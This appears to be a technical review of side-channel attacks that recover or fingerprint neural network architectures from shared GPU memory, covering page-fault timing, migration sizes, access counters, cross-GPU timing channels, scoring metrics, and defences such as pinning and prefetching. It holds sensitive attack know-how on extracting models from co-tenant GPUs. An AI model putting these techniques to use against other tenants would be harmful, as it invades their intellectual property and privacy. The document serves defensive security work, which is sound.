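# Defending neural network architectures against side channels in shared GPU memory

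## Shared GPU memory and what another tenant can observe

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs a neural network layer by layer and must load each layer's data before computing it. When several users share one GPU, or when someone can monitor the wires that feed it, the timing and size of these data transfers can reveal which layers the network has. Such leaks are called side channels because information escapes through timing, contention or traffic rather than through the program's intended output. The information to protect here is the network's architecture, meaning the number, types, sizes and connections of its layers, not the weights it learned in training. Security researchers call the users of a shared machine "tenants", the model's owner the "victim" and the observer the "spy".

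Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, rank the architecture as the most valuable thing to steal, because an attacker who has it can go on to infer the weights and training settings, and can craft inputs that fool the model. An attacker who can only query the model can train an imitation on its answers, but this takes very many queries and reveals little about the model's internals. The case for protecting the architecture is weaker for a tenant who runs a published model, whose layers anyone can look up, though that tenant may still want to hide which model it is.

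### Why each layer moves its own amount of data

A layer takes in one array of numbers, its input feature map, and writes out another, its output feature map. In a network for images, a feature map is a stack of two-dimensional grids, the channels. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, the filters, across the input to produce the output, and it has to read all of those weights on every run. Their size in memory follows from the layer's shape:

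filter size = input channels × filter width × filter height × output channels × 4 bytes

Each weight is a single-precision number, which takes 4 bytes. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels therefore reads 288 KB of weights. Doubling both channel counts raises this to 1,152 KB, and doubling them again raises it to 4,608 KB.

A pooling layer, by contrast, has no weights. It shrinks a feature map, for instance by keeping the largest value in each small patch, and only writes a new, smaller output. An activation layer applies a simple function to every number and can work on data that the previous layer has just written. The sequence of large reads, fresh writes and periods of little activity over one pass through the network therefore resembles the layer list. Layers with different shapes can take the same space, as when one has 64 channels in and 128 out and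 another has the reverse. But one layer's output channels are normally the next layer's input channels, so a spy who sees the whole sequence can rule out many candidates. The order also stays the same from one input to the next, so a spy who gets a noisy reading can wait for another.

### GPU memory and unified memory

Research on these leaks mostly concerns NVIDIA GPUs. These GPUs have many compute units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own small L1 cache. All the SMs share a larger L2 cache, which sits between them and the GPU's own memory (80 GB on an H100). The CPU has a separate and usually much larger memory, connected to the GPU by PCIe or NVIDIA's faster NVLink. Hardware units called copy engines move data between the two memories.

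Programs use virtual addresses, and a page table records where each fixed-size page of virtual memory lies in physical memory. Reading the page table is slow, so the GPU caches recent translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), with a small one close to the SMs and a larger one behind it.

Transfers between the CPU and GPU take long enough to notice because the link between them has much less bandwidth than GPU memory. *EMBER* (Lemes Galera, Georgoulakis Misegiannis and colleagues, 2026) puts GPU memory at 15 to 150 times the bandwidth of PCIe and about 9 times that of NVLink-C2C, the version of NVLink that joins a CPU and a GPU on one module.

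In the older style of GPU programming, which Wang and colleagues call copy-then-execute, a program reserves GPU memory, copies everything it needs across the link, and only then starts its kernels (the programs that run on the GPU). Unified memory removes the explicit copy by giving the CPU and GPU a single address space and moving pages between their memories when either one accesses them. According to *AutoUVM* (2026), NVIDIA introduced its version, Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), with CUDA 6.0, and the later Pascal generation of GPUs added page movement on demand. Moving pages on demand also permits oversubscription, where a program allocates more memory than the GPU has. For example, a program can allocate 120 GB on an 80 GB GPU, and the driver keeps evicting the least recently used pages to make room.

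Whether a model can leak through page migration depends on how its memory was allocated. According to *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026), UVM fully services page faults for memory from cudaMallocManaged but does not service them for memory from cudaMalloc, the ordinary allocator. A model held entirely in cudaMalloc memory therefore has no page migrations to observe, although its use of the caches and of GPU memory can still leak information about it. Many deployments are like this, as Lemes Galera and colleagues report that production systems tend to place data manually or disable UVM. Their measurements suggest why: a sort that took 4.1 seconds when its data fit in GPU memory took 1,150 seconds when the data was 1.5 times the size of that memory.

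A program may be unsafe even if its source code never calls cudaMallocManaged. NVIDIA's *Unified Memory* lists plain malloc among the allocators whose pages can migrate on systems with full unified-memory support, which include recent Linux machines with the right kernel and driver.

A programmer using unified memory can avoid faults by prefetching or mapping a range. Prefetching replaces many small transfers with one bulk transfer. Mapping leaves the data in CPU memory and avoids both faults and migrations, but the GPU then fetches individual cache lines over the link, so every read of uncached data creates traffic there.

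### The path of one page fault

Allen and Ge (2021), in *In-Depth Analyses of Unified Virtual Memory System for GPU Accelerated Computing*, traced what happens when the GPU touches a page that its memory does not hold:

1. A GPU thread reads an address, and the nearest TLB has no translation for it. The request passes to the GPU's memory management unit, which finds no valid entry in the page table either. The thread can carry on with any instruction that does not need the missing value.
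2. The memory management unit writes the details into the fault buffer, a circular array on the GPU that the driver manages from the CPU side.
3. The GPU sends an interrupt across the link, which wakes a driver thread on the CPU if none is awake.
4. The driver reads waiting faults in a batch of up to 256 and handles together all those that fall in the same 2 MB block of address space.
5. For each block the driver finds room in GPU memory, evicting another block if there is none, and instructs the copy engines to bring the pages over. It also updates the page tables. If the page has never held any data, there is nothing to copy, and the driver only has to map an empty one.
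6. The driver issues a replay. The stalled accesses run again, and this time they succeed.

Handling a page fault takes thousands of GPU cycles. *GPUVM* (2024) found that the CPU's part took up to seven times as long as the page transfer itself. A spy therefore has a long event to time, most of which happens in software.

In step 5, the first access to a layer's weights causes a fault and a copy because the weights already exist in CPU memory, while the first access to a fresh output buffer causes only a fault. This difference matters for identifying layer types. UMProbe, Wang and colleagues' attack, relies mainly on these delays and sizes.

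The faults also follow the program's logic quite closely. Allen and Ge ran a vector addition in which each of 32 threads read one page from each of two arrays and wrote to a page of a third. The first batch held 56 faults, the most that one TLB on their Titan V could have outstanding. No write fault appeared until the driver had served all 64 reads, because the GPU had to compute each sum before storing it.

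The driver usually moves more than the page that faulted. It moves data in units of 64 KB, even on x86 machines with 4 KB pages, and each 2 MB block contains 32 such units. Yang and Jog describe the prefetcher in *LÆGIS* as a binary tree over the block, with the 32 units as its leaves. When more than half of the leaves under any node are in GPU memory, the driver fetches the rest.

Suppose a single thread reads a block from start to end. The faults on units 0 and 1 bring in one unit each. The fault on unit 2 makes three of the first four units resident, so the prefetcher brings in unit 3 too. The fault on unit 4 brings in four units, and the next two faults bring in eight and sixteen, filling the block in six movements. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, measured the same 1-1-2-4-8-16 sequence on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, where the prefetcher also serves migrations that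 a hardware access counter triggers without a fault.

Because of the prefetcher, an observer sees only a rounded measure of the memory a thread needs. For example, a thread that needs only the first five units of a block causes four faults and moves eight units. Small layers can therefore look alike, while a layer of several megabytes should stay recognisable. The driver's settings also affect the trace. When Yang and Jog raised the prefetch threshold from 1% to 91% for a matrix multiplication, the number of fault batches rose from 149 to 1,310. A classifier that a spy has trained under one configuration will probably work less well under another.

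### How tenants come to share a GPU

Time slicing, one of several ways to share a GPU among tenants, gives each process the GPU in turn. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, it provides no memory or fault isolation between those processes. It is also the easiest arrangement to set up. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* describes it as software only, available on every NVIDIA instance type AWS offers, and a good fit for inference services that idle between requests.

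MPS, the Multi-Process Service, lets kernels from several processes run at the same time, possibly on the same SM. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, call it unsuitable for mutually distrustful tenants because it lacks separate address spaces. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, however, says that each process has a fully isolated address space and that an MPS server normally accepts processes from only one user. This disagreement hardly matters for side channels, because two kernels on the same SM compete for the same cache even if their address spaces are separate.

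NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven instances, each with its own crossbar ports, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and memory buses. vGPU is NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, each with its own guest driver and a fixed portion of GPU memory. It can use time slicing, MIG or, on two recent GPU models, time slicing inside a MIG instance.

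Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant from the machine's operator rather than from other tenants. It keeps the tenant's virtual machine in protected memory, encrypts data passing between the CPU and GPU, and denies the host access to that protected memory and the GPU's memory. Yang and Jog follow the usual practice of excluding side channels from its threat model.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that tenants in separate containers, each with its own MIG instance, still depend on one GPU driver, so the software part of the page-fault path can remain shared even after the hardware has been split.

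### Three observers

The weakest observer is a tenant on the same GPU with no special privileges. This spy can run a program and time it, but cannot read the victim's memory, the fault buffer or the traffic on the link. When the victim fills the L2 cache, saturates the link or keeps the driver busy with faults, the spy's own accesses, copies or migrations take longer. The spy uses the pattern of delays to infer the victim's activity.

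Some systems also let ordinary programs read performance counters, which is easier still. *NVBleed* (2025) documents both kinds of leak on the NVLink connections between GPUs. Its attack recognised applications from a set of 18 inside one virtual machine, and a related attack worked between virtual machines on Google's cloud. Wang and colleagues list two older attacks by co-resident programs, Rendered Insecure and Leaky DNN, that relied on counts of cache and memory transactions. The attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier work that achieved this in public clouds.

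Researchers often estimate how much a shared part can leak to such a tenant by building a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs use the part to send bits to each other. The bit rate is a rough guide to the channel's capacity, but a poor guide to how much of an architecture a spy would recover, because a real victim does not cooperate.

Someone with physical access to the hardware, such as the buyer of a device with a model inside it or a technician in a data centre, can attach a probe to the PCIe bus. Under unified memory, both the fault requests and the pages themselves cross that bus, so this observer can directly measure how long each fault took to handle, how long each migration took and how many bytes moved. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, on edge hardware such as that in autonomous vehicles, and cite earlier work that recovered GPU activity from the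 bus with about 98% accuracy. If the bus is unencrypted, the observer can also read the weights, and losing them is worse than losing the architecture. Encryption hides the contents but does not by itself hide when a transfer happens or how long it is.

On data-centre GPUs, the probe misses traffic between the SMs and GPU memory because that traffic stays inside the chip package. If a model fits in GPU memory and its owner copies it there only once, the probe captures little after loading except inputs, outputs and kernel launch commands.

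The strongest observer is a privileged host, meaning the hypervisor, the operating system or an administrator who controls them. Without confidential computing, the hypervisor has full access to system memory and GPU memory, according to an ACM Queue article on the H100. Such a host can read the model directly, so it needs a side channel only when the tenant turns confidential computing on. NVIDIA disables all performance counters in that mode to prevent their use in side-channel attacks, but the host still carries the encrypted traffic and can time the transfers. Outsiders have trouble establishing what else the host might learn, because NVIDIA has disclosed only part of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from scattered sources and from experiments on the GPU kernel module, the system's only open-source component.

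A defence against one of these observers may not work against another. For instance, giving tenants coarser timers does not affect a bus probe with its own clock, and separating cache banks does not stop a host from timing transfers.

### Extraction and fingerprinting

A spy can use the same trace for two tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. One is architecture extraction, which means recovering the layer structure of a network the spy has never seen. The usual score is layer sequence accuracy, which is calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered layer list into the true one, dividing by the length of the true list, and subtracting the result from one. A spy who recovers a 20-layer network with one layer missing and another of the wrong type scores 90%. Wang and colleagues report 95% for almost all of their test networks.

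Fingerprinting is a weaker result. The spy records traces of known models in advance and later picks the model whose trace best matches the victim's. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this method to tell large language models apart with about 90% accuracy.

The two percentages are not comparable, because a fingerprinting score depends on the length of the list (a blind guess among ten models is right one time in ten). The method also cannot correctly identify a network that is not on the list. If the victim runs a public model on the list, however, a correct match reveals the whole architecture, because the spy can look it up. Fingerprinting is also likely to be harder to stop than extraction, because it needs only one stable difference between the candidates, such as the total number of bytes moved. A defence that scrambles the order of layers well enough to ruin extraction can therefore leave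 fingerprinting almost unaffected.

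## Finding and measuring what page movement reveals

Concern that unified memory exposes a network's layers dates to 2022, when Wang and colleagues built the extraction attack UMProbe. Earlier attacks on GPUs had relied on kernel run times and on counts of memory reads and writes. Both are noisier under unified memory, where a kernel's run time includes waiting for pages and that wait overlaps with computation by varying amounts. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded each kernel's fault latency (how long the system took to handle its page faults), migration latency (how long the pages took to copy) and migration size (how many bytes moved).

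### Which layers cause faults and migrations

The test networks ran in Darknet, an open-source framework that Wang and colleagues modified to allocate every layer's memory with cudaMallocManaged. Under unified memory, a kernel's first access to a region causes page faults, and a copy follows only if the region already holds data.

A convolutional layer causes page faults both with and without data migration. Its first kernel initializes the output feature map. Because that region is new, the GPU faults but has nothing to copy. A later kernel multiplies the input by the filter weights, which Darknet has loaded into CPU memory, so this kernel faults and waits for the weights to migrate. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, follows the same order.

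A pooling layer triggers page faults when it writes its output to new memory, and it has no weights to copy. The shortcut layers of ResNets (networks in which some connections skip over layers) behave the same way, because a shortcut begins by writing an earlier feature map to a new region. Activation layers and normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers in a feature map, work in place on the previous layer's output, which is already in GPU memory.

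| Layer type | What it touches for the first time | Page faults | Migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, fully connected | A new output, and weights held in CPU memory | Yes | Yes |
| Pooling, shortcut | A new output | Yes | No |
| Normalisation, activation | Nothing | No | No |

The pattern depends on first touches, so a service that loads its model once and never evicts it would show the pattern only at startup. A service that starts a new process for each job, or that oversubscribes GPU memory, would show all or part of it repeatedly.

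Migration size is the most direct of the three signals. In the Darknet reference network, a small image classifier, it almost equalled the size of the filters in every convolutional layer. The size formula from the previous section gives, for a layer with 256 input channels, 3 × 3 filters and 512 output channels:

256 × 3 × 3 × 512 × 4 bytes = 4,718,592 bytes = 4,608 KiB

A figure caption in the UMProbe paper gives the migration size of one convolutional layer as "4608B", but the unit must be KiB (1,024 bytes), because 4,608 bytes would not fill a whole number of 4 KB pages. The same caption gives 2304B for two layers of ResNet-18, which matches 3 × 3 filters with 256 input and 256 output channels only if the unit is KiB.

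A spy does this calculation backwards. A transfer of 4,718,592 bytes holds 1,179,648 weights, which fits 3 × 3 filters with 256 input channels and 512 output channels, or with 128 and 1,024. It also fits 1 × 1 filters with 768 input channels and 1,536 output channels. If the previous layer had 256 output channels, 3 × 3 filters with 512 outputs are by far the most likely answer. Rounding to the driver's 64 KB units doesn't disguise this transfer, because 4,608 KiB is exactly 72 units, but it does hide a small first layer. A layer with 3 colour channels, 3 × 3 filters and 16 outputs needs only 1,728 bytes, and the driver still moves 64 KB.

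### What UMProbe recovered from each signal

UMProbe turns these measurements into a layer list in two stages. A recurrent neural network uses each kernel's measurements to estimate the probability of each layer type. A decoder then picks the most likely sequence for the whole run and merges kernels that belong to the same layer. Wang and colleagues trained the attack on randomly generated networks and tested it on eight well-known ones, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets.

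Layer sequence accuracy was around 50% with fault latency alone or migration size alone. Using all three page signals together raised it to at least 80% on AlexNet, VGG-16 and two small Darknet networks. When the attack also had counts of reads and writes in the L2 cache, average accuracy rose to about 95%, and every network scored above 90%. Much of this gain came from normalisation and activation layers, which cause no page activity and are hard to tell apart without cache data.

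The cache counts alone did about as well as the three page signals. Even if a defence eliminated every fault and migration, a spy with access to cache activity would therefore still do about as well as a spy with only a bus probe did before the defence. The 95% figure assumes an attacker with both kinds of access. It covers the types and order of the layers but not their sizes, which UMProbe estimates in a separate step using migration size and cache reads.

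The experiment used only one GPU model, the Titan RTX, and one framework. More importantly, Wang and colleagues emulated a bus probe by reading the GPU's performance counters instead of attaching a real one. Counters can link each fault and each byte to a kernel, whereas a probe captures a single stream of packets that the attacker has to divide up. The 95% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker would achieve in practice.

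A defender can use the same shortcut, recording these signals with a profiler instead of buying bus hardware. An attack that fails on clean counter data will probably fail on a noisier recording too. The defender should record a cold start, a period of steady service and a period when GPU memory is overfull. If faults and migrations stop after the cold start and do not return under the heaviest expected load, an attacker can use the page-movement channel only during loading.

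### InferNet and coarse profiles

An attacker who only wants to recognise a known model needs much less than a kernel-by-kernel trace. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used nvprof, NVIDIA's older profiler, in a mode that discards the order of events. For each kernel, this mode reports the number of calls and the total, average, minimum and maximum run times. The study collected 20 profiles, each covering ten inferences, for each of 90 candidate architectures, including image networks and language models.

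On 60 PyTorch models, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) identified every test profile correctly. Several classifiers kept near 100% accuracy with only three features, all of them kernel run times. Removing the features that described memory operations lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point for six of the seven classifiers. So a defence aimed only at page movement would have made almost no difference to this attack.

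The attack was less accurate when the training and test conditions differed. The best classifier scored 71% or 75% when trained on one GPU and tested on another, depending on which GPU was used for training. The best result was 58% when classifiers were trained on PyTorch models and tested on TensorFlow versions. But when Anwar and colleagues trained on profiles from both frameworks, the random forest returned to 100%. An unusual software setup is therefore weak protection if the attacker can install the same software. On Grace Hopper, Nazaraliyev and colleagues saw accuracy fall similarly, to 72%, when they trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's.

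InferNet depends on access to the profiler. NVIDIA later added a setting that restricts profiling to administrators, although not every cloud platform enforces it.

### Scoring an attack on a model

Layer sequence accuracy is the natural score for extraction, but it needs a baseline. Suppose the true network has 20 layers, made up of five rounds of convolution, normalisation, activation and pooling. A spy who measures nothing and guesses the same five rounds without pooling misses five layers and scores 1 − 5/20 = 75%. UMProbe's 50% from a single signal may be no better than an informed guess. The score is negative when the recovered list is more than twice as long as the true one, which could happen if a defence inserts many dummy layers.

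The score also weights all edits equally. Missing one activation layer counts as much as missing a shortcut connection, though an engineer copying the network could easily restore the activation. Layer sizes need a separate measure, such as the share of convolutional layers whose channel counts and filter size are all correct.

For fingerprinting, plain accuracy is fine if the victim is equally likely to run any model on the list. Otherwise it can mislead. If nine jobs in ten use the same model, a spy who always names that model is right 90% of the time without looking at anything. The F1 score is a better choice here. It combines precision (of the times the spy named a model, how often that was correct) with recall (of the times the model ran, how often the spy named it):

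F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a spy names a model 50 times and is right 40 times, precision is 80%. If the model actually ran 80 times, recall is 50%, and F1 is about 62%. Averaging F1 over all models gives each the same weight. With ten models, a spy who always names the most common one gets an F1 of 95% for that model and zero for the other nine, an average of 9.5%.

Both kinds of score become easier to read as the share of the spy's advantage that survives the defence:

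remaining advantage = (defended accuracy − blind accuracy) ÷ (undefended accuracy − blind accuracy)

The same drop in attack accuracy can remove most of one leak but very little of another, depending on how well a blind guess scores. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%. For extraction with a blind score of 75%, the attacker keeps 5/20, or 25%, of the original advantage over guessing. For fingerprinting among 20 equally likely models, where a blind guess scores 5%, the attacker keeps 75/90, or 83%.

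### Scoring a signal without an attack

Wang and colleagues also proposed an effectiveness score that a defender can compute before building any attack. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and so lets them compare quantities in different units. They computed it once across the layers of a network and once across ten runs of the same layer:

effectiveness score = variation between layers ÷ variation between runs

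A signal scores highly if it differs a lot from one layer to the next and barely changes when the network runs again. These are the values for the Darknet reference network:

| Signal | Variation between layers | Variation between runs | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache writes | 1.55 | 0.0017 | 873 |
| Migration size | 3.55 | 0.0081 | 437 |
| Migration latency | 3.58 | 0.012 | 294 |
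| Fault latency | 2.24 | 0.095 | 23 |
| Kernel run time | 1.81 | 0.11 | 17 |
| GPU memory writes | 1.56 | 0.22 | 7 |
| L2 cache reads | 1.71 | 0.46 | 4 |
| GPU memory reads | 1.34 | 0.51 | 3 |

The score poorly predicts how well an attack will work. Migration size scores nearly twenty times as high as fault latency, yet each alone gave UMProbe about 50%. One likely reason is that migration size is zero for every layer without weights. A signal that is mostly zero and occasionally very large varies greatly between layers, but it cannot distinguish pooling layers from activation layers.

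The score is more useful for comparing one signal before and after a defence. Giving all layers the same traffic pushes the numerator towards zero, while adding random noise raises the denominator. Since a spy can average noise away over many runs, a defender who relies on noise should also compute the score on averaged traces. The denominator must exclude layers where the signal is always zero, because their coefficient of variation is undefined.

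### Measuring the capacity of a channel

*SLAC* (2026) studies the cache that the CPU and GPU share on Apple chips. It first uses covert channels to measure throughput and noise tolerance, then turns to real GPU programs.

Raw speed is not a fair measure of such a channel, because a sender can always go faster by accepting more errors. Channel capacity corrects for this:

C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

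Here R is the raw bit rate, e is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong, and H(e) is the information lost per bit. For a channel running at 10,000 bits per second with 10% errors, H(0.1) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 10,000 × (1 − 0.469), or about 5,310 bits per second. At 50% errors, the received bits carry no information about the sent bits, so the capacity is zero.

*Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a channel whose raw bit rate far exceeds its capacity. The paper simulates channels that use the extra refreshes memory chips perform to protect against RowHammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory corrupts its neighbours. Sending one bit at a time, the channel ran at 38.6 kilobits per second. Sending two bits at a time doubled the raw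 rate to 76.8 kilobits per second, but 29% of the bits were wrong, and the capacity was only 10.1 kilobits per second.

The formula assumes that bits only flip, that zeros and ones are equally likely to flip, and that errors are independent. Real channels also drop and insert bits, and researchers count these errors differently. If the first bit of a 1,000-bit random message goes missing, the edit distance is one, for an error rate of 0.1%. Under the Hamming distance, which compares messages position by position, about half of the bits are wrong because everything after the gap has shifted. Nazaraliyev and colleagues compute their error rates from edit distance, so putting those rates into the formula gives only an approximation.

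Small samples are another problem. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.5% at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100. The formula gives capacities of about 48 and 56 bits per second, so doubling the raw rate added only about 8 bits per second. But the tests used messages of around 200 bits, where 0.5% is a single wrong bit. Even if a 200-bit message had no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence.

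If the sender uses more than two signal levels, the tester needs a full table of how often each sent value produces each received value. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) uses such a table to compute capacity, the average number of bits that a receiver with unlimited computing power could learn from each symbol. In one test, the sender chose among 257 values, which allows a maximum of about 8 bits per symbol, and the measured capacity was 4.0 bits.

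A defence can remove most of a channel's capacity and still leave enough to leak an architecture, because an architecture takes few bits to describe. Identifying one of 20 equally likely models takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. A list of 20 layers, each of six possible types, takes at most 52 bits. If a defence cuts a channel from 10,000 bits per second to 100, it removes 99% of the capacity, but one second of observation could in principle still reveal the whole list. Only an attack on real models can establish how much of it a victim would actually leak.

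### A procedure for testing a defence

Published attacks are an uneven basis for judging defences. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 side-channel attack papers from 2014 to 2024 and found an average of 5.72 full or partial flaws in how each measured its results. Among the papers to which each check applied, 37% had not tested the effect of noise at all, and 43% did not fully state how many samples their attacks needed. A defender who uses such an attack as a benchmark inherits its gaps. The following procedure is meant to avoid the worst of them.

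1. **Record a baseline.** Write down the GPU, driver version, framework, prefetch settings and list of models, since a change in any of them can alter the trace. Run the attack with no defence and compute the blind score. The undefended attack has to work well, or a low score later will prove nothing. For extraction, keep the test networks out of the training set. For fingerprinting, keep whole runs together, so that pieces of one run do not end up in both training and test data.

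2. **Apply the defence and retrain the attacker.** An attack trained on undefended traces may fail merely because the new traces look unfamiliar. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), a study of leaks through power use on shared reprogrammable chips, tested a defence that altered the attacker's data by a fixed, public rule. At the strongest setting, retraining on altered data raised accuracy for one of five network architectures from 45.5% to 56.5%, and it helped the attacker with the other four as well. The researchers accordingly claimed no security against an adaptive attacker. The retrained score is the one to publish.

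3. **Allow repeated observation.** Give the attacker 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 traces of the same victim and report accuracy at each number, because averaging 100 runs shrinks independent noise tenfold. The realistic limit depends on the service. If page movement occurs only at loading, the spy gets one trace per restart, while cache activity offers one per request.

4. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the test with other tenants running, on a second GPU model and in a second framework. Let the attacker train on a mixture of these, as in InferNet, since mixed training may undo what looks like protection. Use enough test traces to support the claim: with 100 of them, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

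5. **Measure the cost in the same runs.** Record median and worst-case latency, throughput and peak GPU memory at the exact settings that produced the security result. A developer can otherwise quote the accuracy from a strong setting and the overhead from a weak one. Memory matters because dummy pages take space from other models, and on a GPU that is nearly full they can cause evictions and so create new migrations.

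Bostancı and colleagues report how much their two defences reduce the leak they studied and how they affect performance. Refreshing memory at a fixed rate, regardless of what programs do, removes the leak and lowers performance by 7.0% on chips that tolerate 1,024 activations of a row. The loss grows as chips tolerate fewer activations. Randomising the starting values of the activation counters reduces the channel's capacity by only 86%, but on chips that tolerate just 64 activations it performs 9.2 times as well as the fixed rate. Wang and colleagues did not test the countermeasures they suggest against UMProbe, which include sending migrated data in fixed sizes at a fixed rate, so they give no such figures.

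## Isolating unified memory and its migration hardware

The easiest way to keep page movement from revealing a model's layers is to prevent the movement, which the model's owner can usually do without the operator's help. However, tenants would still share the driver and hardware that move pages, so a spy can learn about a victim from how long the spy's own pages take to move.

### Keeping the model's pages in place

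The simplest method is to copy all the weights into cudaMalloc memory, which never migrates, before the first request. The weights must then fit in GPU memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight, which is too much for an 80 GB GPU. Unified memory would let the owner allocate the full 140 GB and accept the slowdown, but with cudaMalloc the owner has to split the model across two GPUs or compress the weights (at 4 bits each, they take 35 GB). MIG lowers the limit further, because each tenant on an 80 GB GPU divided seven ways gets about 10 GB.

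Some programs work around limited GPU memory by keeping the weights in CPU memory and copying each layer's weights to the GPU just before the layer runs. These copies leak layer sizes more precisely than UVM migration does, because an explicit copy is exactly the size of the data, while the UVM driver rounds to 64 KB units. Explicit copying therefore hides the layers during inference only if the program copies the weights to the GPU once and leaves them there.

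A program that already uses managed memory can keep it and call cudaMemPrefetchAsync to move the weights to the GPU in bulk. This covers only the weights, so layers would still cause faults when they first write to their output buffers. To avoid these faults, the owner should run a dummy inference with the largest input the service will accept before opening it, then reuse the same buffers. The driver may still evict pages when GPU memory runs short. A program can set the GPU as the pages' preferred location, but NVIDIA does not guarantee that the driver will follow this hint, and other hints can override it.

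Pinning solves the capacity problem by keeping the weights permanently in CPU memory, but the GPU must then read them over the slow link. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel*, the language-model server SGLang streamed weights from CPU memory at about 58 GB/s. At that rate, a model with 14 GB of weights needs 0.24 seconds for each pass, which limits a single request to about four tokens (word fragments) per second. The host also cannot reclaim pinned pages for other programs. Because the GPU rereads the weights on every pass, a bus probe can observe the layers again with each token.

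| Measure | Capacity limit | Main cost | Activity left after loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy once into cudaMalloc memory | GPU memory | The programmer manages all buffers | No page activity |
| Prefetch managed memory, then warm up | GPU memory | A slower start | None, unless the driver evicts pages |
| Pin the weights in CPU memory | CPU memory | Every pass reads across the link | Link traffic, but no faults or migrations |
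| Turn unified memory off for all tenants | GPU memory | Programs that rely on it need rewriting | No page activity from any tenant |

Only the operator can apply the last measure, and the right setting depends on the machine. On Linux systems with a PCIe GPU, Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) lets the GPU use ordinary malloc memory through page faults. A 2024 copy of NVIDIA's driver source, hosted by DragonFly BSD, includes a flag that disables HMM. The flag has no effect if the GPU has hardware support for reading such memory, as on Grace Hopper, NVIDIA's combined CPU and GPU module.

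### Leaks through pinned memory

Pinned memory can also leak information to a tenant on a different GPU. Transfers between a GPU and CPU memory pass through the host's memory controller, as do table lookups by the IOMMU, which translates the addresses devices use and confines each device to the memory it may access. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* describes a spy that timed reads of its own pinned buffer while a victim on a second GPU wrote to host memory. The spy's reads slowed by about 80 nanoseconds when the victim spread its writes over many pages at 4 GB/s, but not when it wrote at the same rate to a small region that it kept reusing.

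This channel is a smaller threat to an architecture than to a user's privacy. The signal came mainly from data that the GPU wrote to the CPU's memory. Transfers in the other direction, which carry the weights, changed the median read time by no more than 3 nanoseconds. A few tests with small regions gave ambiguous results, so the researchers do not call that direction safe. They used the channel to infer the length of a language model's answers and, for some models, whether it had refused a request, but they did not recover any layers. The leak also needs sustained traffic, and it did not appear in a production setup (the server vLLM with the LMCache add-on) that moved its data in short bursts.

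The researchers tested placing the two tenants' buffers on separate memory controllers, using a server with two processor sockets that each had their own controller. When the buffers shared a controller, the victim slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds. When they were separated, the difference was 0.3 nanoseconds, which leaves an adaptive attacker little signal to recover by averaging, at least on this channel. The researchers did not measure the drawbacks of this placement, which include limiting where the scheduler can put each tenant. Turning the IOMMU off also removed the signal, but this is inadvisable on a shared machine because it removes a barrier between each device and other tenants' memory.

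### Why loading still leaks

None of these measures hides model loading. The weights have to reach the GPU at least once, and the time this takes depends on their total size. The framework also allocates buffers and reads files in an order that differs between models.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured how well this start-up burst identifies a model on Grace Hopper. They extracted 65 features of the burst from each trace, including when it began, how activity developed afterwards and how many memory regions were active. They trained a classifier on 80 traces of each of 20 language models, recorded on CloudLab, a research cloud. They tested it on 20 traces of each model from Lambda, a commercial provider whose machine ran different driver and CUDA versions. The classifier identified the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

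An owner can limit this leak by rarely restarting the service, since the spy gets one burst per restart. An operator could also load models before admitting other tenants to the machine. Both ideas are untested, and neither suits a serverless platform, which starts models on demand while other customers' workloads are running.

### Shared access counters on Grace Hopper

The 72% figure comes from PAGE404, an attack on the way Grace Hopper moves pages. On this module, the GPU can read CPU memory without a page fault, so the driver relies on access counts to find pages worth moving. The GPU counts its accesses to CPU memory. When a counter reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU writes a notification to a buffer and interrupts the CPU, and the driver moves the page. Unlike a page fault, this does not stall the GPU thread.

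Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, arranged in 8 sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, so the table can track 512 MB at a time. A region's physical address determines which set it uses. When a set is full, one of its counters is reassigned to the new region and the old count is lost. The hardware first replaces counters that have counted fewer than seven accesses, starting with the lowest count. If there are none, it replaces the least recently used counter.

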